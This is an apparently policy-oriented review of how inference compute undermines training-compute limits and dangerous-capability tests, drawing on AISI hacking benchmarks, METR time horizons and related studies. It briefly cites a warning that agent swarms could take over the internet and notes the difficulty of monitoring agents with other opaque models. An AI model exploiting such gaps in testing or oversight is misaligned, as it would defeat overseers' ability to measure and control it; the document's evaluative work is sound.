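A limit on training works only if a model below it can't catch up by using more inference compute. Scher and colleagues name inference scaling as an early sign that their plan could weaken if governments delay. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a MIRI fellowship project, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this concern on public benchmark results.

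Ruiloba Portilla grouped the results by training compute and by the number of tokens each model used, then compared the ten best scores in each group. The main analysis used four benchmarks covering science, competition mathematics, expert-level questions and reasoning over long documents. Scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher with the same number of tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70% on a set of graduate-level science questions, while those trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million.

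Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fit an earlier estimate of one to two orders, and Ord's rule of thumb, which uses a factor of 0.7, also implies about 1.4. At 1.4 orders, a developer who stays under a training compute limit needs about 25 times as much inference compute to match a model trained with ten times the compute.

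A 25-fold surcharge might not last long. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a broad set of benchmarks at a given score falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 under a different calculation that leaves out an outlier. Either rate would cancel the surcharge within about a year. But part of the fall comes from newly trained models, which the agreement would hold back, so prices would presumably fall more slowly under a halt.

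The finding that scores level off is the best evidence that training limits can still work. But it comes mostly from exam-style questions, which take far fewer tokens than AISI's longest hacking tasks. Ruiloba Portilla also didn't study repeated attempts with a filter to pick out the successes, which is how an attacker might well use a small model. And the number of tokens models can use before their scores level off has generally grown over time.

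Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about Ord's other scenario, in which each model's output trains the next. The data can't show whether companies do this successfully, but they show that conditions favour it. Inference is getting cheaper, and companies increasingly build models that are small for the amount of training they get, which makes them cheap to run. MIRI's agreement has a separate limit of 10²³ operations on post-training, which might restrict the last step. But most of the computation in such a loop is inference, so inspectors would have to distinguish runs that produce training material from runs that serve customers.

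### A brake for later use

Many employees of the leading AI companies want something short of a halt. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them. According to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, they also wanted the government to support international efforts but didn't define the mechanisms.

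OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's endorsement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". After the Hugging Face break-in, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma in that headline is that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to the others.

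In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately. They said coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. One of the warnings behind such calls came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In Johnson's article, Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects that Amodei didn't explain how the attack would work, persist or escape the police.

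Even if the danger is real, a pacing policy needs a measurement to trigger it. IFP, another think tank, proposes thresholds for the automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move computing power and staff either to safety work or to inference and new applications. Someone would have to measure how much of the research AI was doing inside the company before any release, where release-time assurance is weakest. Pacing therefore depends on better assurance. It could also increase the need for assurance, because a company that chose applications would deploy more agents.

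### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and would give up a lot to avoid it, while Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about permanent new government powers. But much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence could help answer.

- **Do scores on dangerous tasks level off as budgets grow?** If they do, one generous test can find most of what a model can do, and limits on training keep their force. If they keep rising, both approaches miss something.

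- **How quickly do expensive abilities become cheap, and how fast do agents take on longer jobs?** Slow change would suit periodic tests and ordinary lawmaking. Under fast change, approvals would go out of date and a limit on training would have to keep falling.

- **Do a model's test results predict how an agent built on it behaves?** Nadella's approach is attractive partly because it doesn't need them to. The less they predict, the more weight falls on outside controls, or on a halt.

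- **Would known precautions have prevented the incidents of 2026?** Kapoor and Narayanan think so in the Hugging Face case. If the same is true of the others, the immediate problem is that companies don't use the methods they have, though this wouldn't show that those methods can hold more capable agents.

- **Do existing laws cover risks that arise after training?** Defenders of current rules point to long-standing duties to monitor products. Those duties may not apply to general-purpose models, to use inside a company, or to abilities that appear only at high spending.

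- **Can people or software stop an agent in time?** Nadella wants models to show their reasoning but warns that nobody yet knows how to make it reliably faithful. If companies use one opaque model to watch another, they may end up with what Nadella calls "nested black boxes".

- **Can outsiders check what companies and governments tell them?** An auditor needs access to a company's systems, and an inspector under MIRI's agreement needs access to its chips. If neither can get it, certificates and limits on training both rest on trust.

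## Whether a test at one compute budget still measures what a model can do

A model that fails a test on a limited token budget may be unable to do the task, or it may have run out of tokens. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) gives an extreme example. With a budget of 115,000 output tokens, a model passed only 1 of 48 attempts to build a simulation. It usually failed because it used up the budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62. A tester who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

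Brown's criticism of cheap safety tests depends on how often testers make this mistake, and researchers at AISI have tried to measure it.

### AISI's experiment

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, report on up to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. The main experiment used three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The paper also includes results from AISI's earlier tests on two hacking benchmarks, one with ten models and the other with five. The newest model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

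In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts at every task, five with feedback and five without. The feedback showed whether an answer was right or, in medicine, how many points it had earned; without it, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers in any attempt, but the harness ended the attempt if the model kept giving the same answer. When the history grew past 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with the model's summary of it. In the hacking tests, models made five attempts at each task, always with feedback on whether they had succeeded.

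Every model in the main experiment used the same plain harness. McFadyen and colleagues didn't tune it to particular benchmarks or try elaborate search methods, so they regard their results as a lower bound on what extra inference compute can achieve.

### How to read the curves

For each attempt, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first gave its best answer. They then calculated a cumulative success curve, which is a capability curve of the form

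S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t]

where N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score in attempt i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it reached that score. The bracket equals 1 if the model got there within t tokens and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a task. It succeeds after 2 million tokens in the first, 8 million in the second and 30 million in the third, and never succeeds in the fourth. The curve of success rate against token budget therefore rises to 25% at 2 million tokens, 50% at 8 million and 75% at 30 million. A tester with a budget of 5 million tokens per attempt would have reported 25%.

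The curve counts any correct answer, even one the model later abandoned. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. The curve is therefore a better measure of a model's usefulness to an attacker, who can test each answer, than to a patient, who has to trust one.

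To draw a curve like this, the tester records long runs and reads off where each one stood at smaller budgets. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, notes that this differs from rerunning the agent under each budget and telling it to keep within the limit. An agent that knew it had few tokens might work differently. The electronics study suggests the difference is small. In small samples, the agent passed all four runs when the researchers stated the old budget but enforced the larger one, and a running count of the tokens left made no significant difference to its results.

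To decide whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model that gains 0.6 points over the last doubling of tokens has a slope of 2. The researchers treated a slope below 1 as a plateau.

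A finding that models are "still improving" can rest on very few runs, especially in mathematics, because a slope of 1 is enough to count as continued growth. FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark, had only 12 problems, so each model made 60 attempts in each feedback condition. One success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score and produces a slope of 5.5. On AISI's 71 short hacking challenges, where each model made 355 attempts, two late successes are needed to reach the threshold.

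### Where larger budgets helped

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 expert-level mathematics problems | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 1 of 6 without feedback, 2 of 6 with it |
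| TerminalBench | 86 command-line jobs | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6 of 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 changes to real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| HealthBench | 100 hard medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Cyber CTFs | 71 short hacking challenges | Not compared | 50 million | Not calculated | 10 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | One simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Not compared | 100 million | Not calculated | 3 of 5 |

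The two large gains are averages. Some models gained little and others a great deal, with a spread of about 11 points on FrontierMath and 10 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

AISI's blog article about the research reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two programming benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%, whereas the paper reports gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points. The starting budgets explain the difference. The paper starts from the most generous budgets in public use, 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro, while the blog starts near the bottom of the usual range. For SWE-Bench Pro, the two budget ranges don't overlap, since the blog's stops at 10 million.

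The two figures show that a programming test with a budget at the top of the normal range measures nearly all the capability this harness can bring out, while one at the bottom misses a lot. TerminalBench limits each task by time instead of tokens, with a median limit of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours, so the lower starting point is probably closer to what testers allow for many of its tasks.

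Flat curves also need careful interpretation. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than nine in ten unsolved attempts ended because the model kept repeating similar answers, well before it ran out of tokens. A larger budget would not have helped those attempts, but a harness that pushed the model towards new approaches might have. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's curve may be flat because the models lack the medical knowledge, the AI judge that marks the answers does not detect improvements, or the harness is unsuitable.

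Hacking scores kept rising as budgets grew, and hacking is the only tested field in which the ability itself is obviously dangerous. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short challenges only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some challenges took up to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an article about tests with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross the threshold at which a company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

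The pattern is similar for longer attacks. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covered seven models released up to February 2026, performance rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, without a plateau. In the later data, two of the five models did level off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview was already completing most of the attack.

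*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), however, describes a joint testing exercise in which doubling one model's budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely raised its score on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, even though the model regularly hit the limit. A modest number of runs could miss the gain from one doubling, which is about 5 points in AISI's example. The model may also have been unable to use the extra tokens. AISI found that many models before November 2025 stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes.

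None of the seven benchmarks measures whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. The steep curves for hacking are weak evidence about those dangers, because extra compute helps most with work an agent can check, and an agent can't check a laboratory procedure by running code.

### What newer models do with more tokens

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older ones couldn't, because it succeeds more often on the same tasks, or because it uses fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues separated these and called them reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two independent attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within that reach, and efficiency is the number of output tokens used per success.

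Reach improved on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which left out The Last Ones because it is a single task. The fitted increase from the oldest model to the newest was 49 percentage points on the short hacking challenges but less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks and showed no clear trend on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

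The efficiency gain was largest in hacking, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many tokens as the oldest on the tasks each could solve. That comparison could be misleading because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. On the 27 challenges that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

As models become more efficient, they can do more with a fixed budget, so small tests should become more informative over time. Greater reach should make them less informative, because the additional tasks tend to be hard. Reach seems to have mattered more in hacking, because newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did. Ruiloba Portilla found a related pattern in public benchmark results, where models with more training gained more from each token on long, hard tasks, while smaller models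 gained more on easy ones.

If this trend has continued, a test with a small budget misses more of what today's models can do than it did for the models in AISI's study. But AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a tester can't assume that a new model retains every ability of the old one.

### Many attempts instead of one

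An attacker can also spend a large budget on repeated attempts. If each has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Five attempts, the number in AISI's study, would all fail 90% of the time. In those cases, the tester would record zero for an ability that an attacker with 100 attempts could probably use.

The formula doesn't hold when attempts aren't independent. Stanford's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on a lecture by Brown, warns that repeated samples may be correlated and repeat the same mistake. If a model misunderstands a piece of software in the same way every time, a hundred attempts to break in are no more likely to succeed than one.

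The formula also fails when testers apply an average success rate to tasks of very different difficulty. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a programming agent solved 27.9% of its tasks at the first attempt and 61.1% within 11 attempts. From the first-attempt rate, the formula predicts about 97%. The agent solved some tasks quickly but had almost no chance on others, even with repeated attempts. The extra attempts roughly doubled the number of solved tasks but used about six times as many tokens.

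Finally, someone has to choose among the outputs, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney point out in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). A hacker can tell whether a break-in worked, but a person with a hundred answers to an obscure exam question may not know which is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised success by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but by only 9.3 points when they weren't.

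The same formula applies to a checker's mistakes, so more attempts make a false success more likely. If a checker wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, 100 bad answers have an 87% chance of producing at least one false success. McFadyen and colleagues used an AI judge for two benchmarks and checked its decisions on the exam against two stronger models. It had wrongly accepted 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, or about 0.05%. At that rate, false successes could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the score over ten attempts and 4.9 over a hundred. The first figure is far too small to explain the gains in the study, but the second would matter in a study that allowed a hundred attempts.

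The researchers also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added about 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. The newest models benefited least, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

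Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* why many short attempts can't replace a long one. If independent attempts each have a small chance of success, reaching a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22 times as many attempts as reaching a 10% chance. The chance of success rises more abruptly as a single attempt gets longer. The number of tokens a model needs for a particular task falls within a fairly narrow range, and an attempt shorter than that is unlikely to succeed. If a task needs about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 2 million tokens each will probably all fail.

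### Why longer tasks need more tokens

An agent uses some of its tokens to think harder and some to carry out the steps of the task. If the token budget is too small to cover those steps, the test doesn't measure the agent's ability. This is mainly a problem for long tasks, and AISI has tried to measure how quickly the number of tokens needed grows with task length.

AISI studied 211 programming tasks from the evaluator METR and 78 of its own hacking challenges. For each task, it compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested model had used to succeed. Tasks that take people longer generally required more tokens, with a lot of variation between tasks. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but doesn't say which quantity the exponent applies to.

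Which quantity is raised to that power makes a large difference. If tokens grow as human time raised to that power, a task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 18 to 60 times as many tokens. If human time grows as tokens raised to that power, the same task needs 60 to about 350 times as many. AISI's examples are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The increase from a minute to an hour is roughly a thousandfold, which is more than either range but much closer to the second.

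If the exponent is 1, the two readings agree, and tokens grow in proportion to human time. AISI describes the relationship this way in its main text, and it is the safest basis for a rough calculation. The Last Ones fits it reasonably well, since 30 million tokens for 20 hours of expert work is 1.5 million an hour. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. If we guess three 40-hour weeks, that is about 8 million tokens an hour, which suggests that the number of tokens needed may rise faster than human time on very long jobs.

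The relationship may be different in other fields. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) measured how many tokens models used per correct answer on mathematical programming puzzles. For most models, this number grew more slowly than the time strong human solvers needed. The comparison included only puzzles that a model could solve fairly reliably, and the models' main weakness was that they failed on harder ones.

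In hacking and programming, longer tasks need more tokens, which explains why average scores rise smoothly with the budget even though the agent goes abruptly from failing each task to solving it. A budget of 1 million tokens is enough for most tasks that take an hour or less, 10 million adds a group of longer ones, and 100 million adds a group of still longer ones. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which distorts estimates of an agent's time horizon. Long tasks probably include many of the most harmful ones, because breaking into a well-defended network usually takes many steps.

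### Better measurement as a cure

Better measurement might fix all of this. Before release, testers could publish whole capability curves, keep raising the budget until scores stopped improving, and estimate the rest of each curve from runs with smaller budgets. They would not need a new form of assurance to do so. McFadyen and colleagues recommend much of this. They also want testers to describe the feedback and number of attempts they allowed, and to compare models at equal budgets.

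A capability curve also stays useful for longer than a single score. When tokens get cheaper, a tester can look further along the same curve to see how well the model does with $100 of tokens. This works until users can afford more tokens than the tester tried.

Testers could also plot the scores of agents and humans against what each costs, as METR (2026) suggests. METR usually draws the agents' curve as flattening sooner. If that is right, an agent can be better value than a person on a small budget and worse on a large one, and a comparison at one budget would miss this reversal.

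AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets, which are large enough that a model's performance has stopped improving. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) uses a similar measure, the smallest budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of its accuracy with no limit and stays at or above that level at all larger budgets. On two sets of routine mathematics problems, the smallest budget in the study, 256 tokens, met this definition. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, no budget met it because some attempts never reached a conclusion and accuracy never settled.

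Testing with a large enough budget therefore works well for easy tests and for benchmarks where extra compute adds little to the score. For hacking, nobody yet knows what budget is enough, because all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI reports that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million.

Irregular proposes a more economic stopping rule based on the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the tester is mostly paying to extend hopeless runs. A small budget can therefore be wasteful. In the electronics study, doubling the budget reduced the energy used per solved task by a factor of 8 to 14.

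The lowest cost per success is a good guide to ordinary use, or to crime that has to cover its costs. It is less useful for judging the threat from a state that wants to get into a particular network and would pay ten times as much.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next. The full evaluation allowed 5 runs on each of 107 tasks at 50 million tokens each, or almost 27 billion tokens. Small tests could therefore give early warning that a new model is stronger. This would help testers, who face rising compute costs and get less time before each release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

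But the same study found that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve. Safety testers most want to know about those tasks, such as the first complete break-in to a type of network that no earlier model could enter. They can't tell whether a model can do such a task just from knowing that it is better than the last one.

Extending the trend in a straight line doesn't solve this either. AISI's example model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A run at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average. The attacker in Brown's argument has $10 million, enough for a million times as many tokens, or six more tenfold increases. A straight line would put that attacker's success rate at about 137%. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the real curve must flatten at some point, but data that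 stop at 100 million tokens can't show where.

Failures are also hard to interpret. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, its true success rate per attempt could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. To rule out a 2% success rate with the same confidence, a company needs about 150 failures in a row, and each attempt at a dangerous task may need tens of millions of tokens.

Better measurement therefore solves part of the problem, and there is strong evidence for testing at several compute budgets, including very large ones. For programming and medical questions, a test with a large budget before release may be nearly enough, at least with the harness the tester used. For hacking, a capability curve replaces a misleading score with a lower bound on what the model can do. A company would still have to explain why the abilities beyond that bound are acceptable, perhaps because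 its safeguards would detect an attacker who ran the model for that long. That explanation depends on what happens after release, so it doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't see how people run it.

### What developers publish

Many published results don't include enough information to place even one point on a curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks or described how to run them. These included research papers, leaderboards, developers' announcements and system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards. Of the 61 sources, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 56% didn't say how many attempts the model made at each task. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave no budget for HealthBench. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave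 more detail for its Kimi K2 Thinking model, reporting 96,000 thinking tokens, 120 turns and eight attempts per question on Humanity's Last Exam.

These figures cover general benchmarks and sources up to May 2026, so they are only a rough guide to how companies report tests of dangerous abilities. In March, AISI described the disclosure of limits in hacking tests as "not yet consistent". In a later account of its Astra model's hacking ability, OpenAI called Astra significantly more token-efficient than GPT-5.6 Sol. Token efficiency describes how few tokens a model needs for a task, and a reader would need a curve of performance against token budget to see how much more the model can do with a very large budget.

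Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives some results at several effort levels, which control how much the model reasons. According to the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026), scores on a hard programming test rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at the maximum, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% or 6% at every setting. A single score for each model would not have shown that effort affected them so differently.

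Effort levels aren't token budgets, so one company's "high" may use many more tokens than another's, and a regulator can't tell from these labels how much an attacker would have to spend. More effort also doesn't always improve results. Anthropic corrected its card to say that Fable 5 had done best at high effort, a setting below the maximum, on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

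## How fast the gap between testing and use may grow

A test budget that seems generous when a model comes out may seem small a year later, once users can afford longer runs and have built better harnesses. How soon that happens depends on how quickly agents take on longer jobs and how quickly running them gets cheaper. Lower prices help testers too, so they don't necessarily widen the gap.

### Hacking tasks at two budgets

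AISI tracks the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. It measured that time for over a third of its short challenges and used experts' estimates for the rest. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, with models given 2.5 million tokens per task. That is almost a sixfold increase each year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or less than a threefold increase each year. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were both well above the trend, but it couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster one.

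AISI kept the budget low because, without a cap, models solved so many of the challenges that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The cap also keeps results comparable over time.

AISI later estimated the horizons at 50 million tokens as well. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at this larger budget. That percentage can't be applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, which covers a longer period and leaves out the newest models. At the current frontier, the horizon is roughly 2 hours with the small budget and 14 hours with the large one. If the small-budget horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it would take about 13 months to rise from 2 hours to 14, so a tester who used only that budget would be about a year behind. If the large-budget trend really is steeper, the tester would fall further behind with each new generation of models.

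The 14-hour figure is uncertain because AISI had to extend its curve past the end of its data. The longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. But other researchers have found that increasing the token budget has a similar effect. The Decoder reports that in tests by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at 50% success rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. In both sets of results, each doubling of the budget made the horizon about 1.6 or 1.7 times as long.

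### METR's horizons

The best-known horizons come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that mostly uses software tasks. In March 2025, METR put the best models' 50% horizon at around 50 minutes, with a doubling about every seven months since 2019 (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan et al., 2025). Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out in November 2026 and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes about 5.6 doublings, and 5.6 doublings in 20 months is one about every 3.6 months.

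A one-week horizon refers to tasks that take people a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and the people METR times are new to the project. Before the November update, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its previous suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31. As a result, the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

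Estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and double their 80% horizons.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. However, doublings don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours,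 although both are tenfold increases.

Models do worse on work that cannot be checked automatically. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

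*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam projected the trend forward with an index of benchmark scores and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. The companies' figures imply horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google on everyday work, so the projection is 133 and 177 times as long. These ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the comparison uses similar models. Part of the remaining difference could come from requests that no agent could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. But the ratios are too large to ignore, and Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

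Benchmark horizons probably overstate what agents can do in ordinary office work. Hacking is more like the benchmark tasks, because an agent can usually see whether an attack has worked. The gap that worries safety testers is likely to grow fastest in hacking.

### The half-life model

A 50% horizon is a poor guide to how far anyone can rely on an agent. In May 2025, Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert between success rates. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, any one of which can ruin it, and the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human work the task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

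success rate = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, or half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

Rearranging the formula gives h × log₂(1/p) as the length of the longest task an agent completes with probability p. For p = 99%, this is 0.0145h, about a seventieth of the half-life. An agent with a two-hour half-life therefore reaches a 99% success rate only on tasks of under two minutes.

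Newer analysis doesn't support a constant failure rate. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the risk of failure change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, its formula is

success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is Ord's model. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, which means an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had about 0.37. In February 2026, Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value for AI at about 0.6.

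| 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant risk | 80% horizon, κ = 0.6 | 99% horizon, constant risk | 99% horizon, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 40 hours | 13 hours | 6 hours | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

The correction makes agents look worse on short tasks and better on long ones. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent succeeds 6% of the time under constant risk but 20% with κ = 0.6. This should discourage a company that wants dependable work, but not an attacker who can keep trying.

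The six-second figure is unreliable, however. METR's usual curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon.

The falling risk may also come from the mix of tasks. In the 2025 essay, Ord pointed out that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, the average risk falls with length even when the risk within each task is constant, because the agent is more likely to have already failed the harder tasks. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that such differences are large. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model's chance of success on a particular task can therefore be far from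 50% even at its 50% horizon, and an attacker gains nothing by retrying a task that the model always fails.

### The cost of a large test

Running AISI's 71 short hacking challenges five times each, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use up to 17.75 billion tokens. That would cost $35,500 at an assumed price of $2 per million tokens. In AISI's work with Irregular in early 2026, however, a 50-million-token run cost about $10, or 20 cents per million tokens. At that rate, the whole set would cost about $3,550. The rate was probably lower because most of an agent's tokens are earlier text that it rereads at every step, and providers usually charge less for text they have just processed. A more expensive model could raise the cost again.

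Either sum is small for a company that trains frontier models. Ruling out a 2% success rate costs more, about $106,500 at AISI's price, because it takes roughly 150 attempts per challenge.

As tasks get longer, human time may cost more than computing. AISI estimates that an agent uses billions of tokens on a week-long task, and a billion tokens cost $200 at AISI's price. If an expert charges $100 an hour, timing one attempt at a 40-hour task costs $4,000, plus the cost of designing the task. METR has few measured times for long tasks, which is consistent with this.

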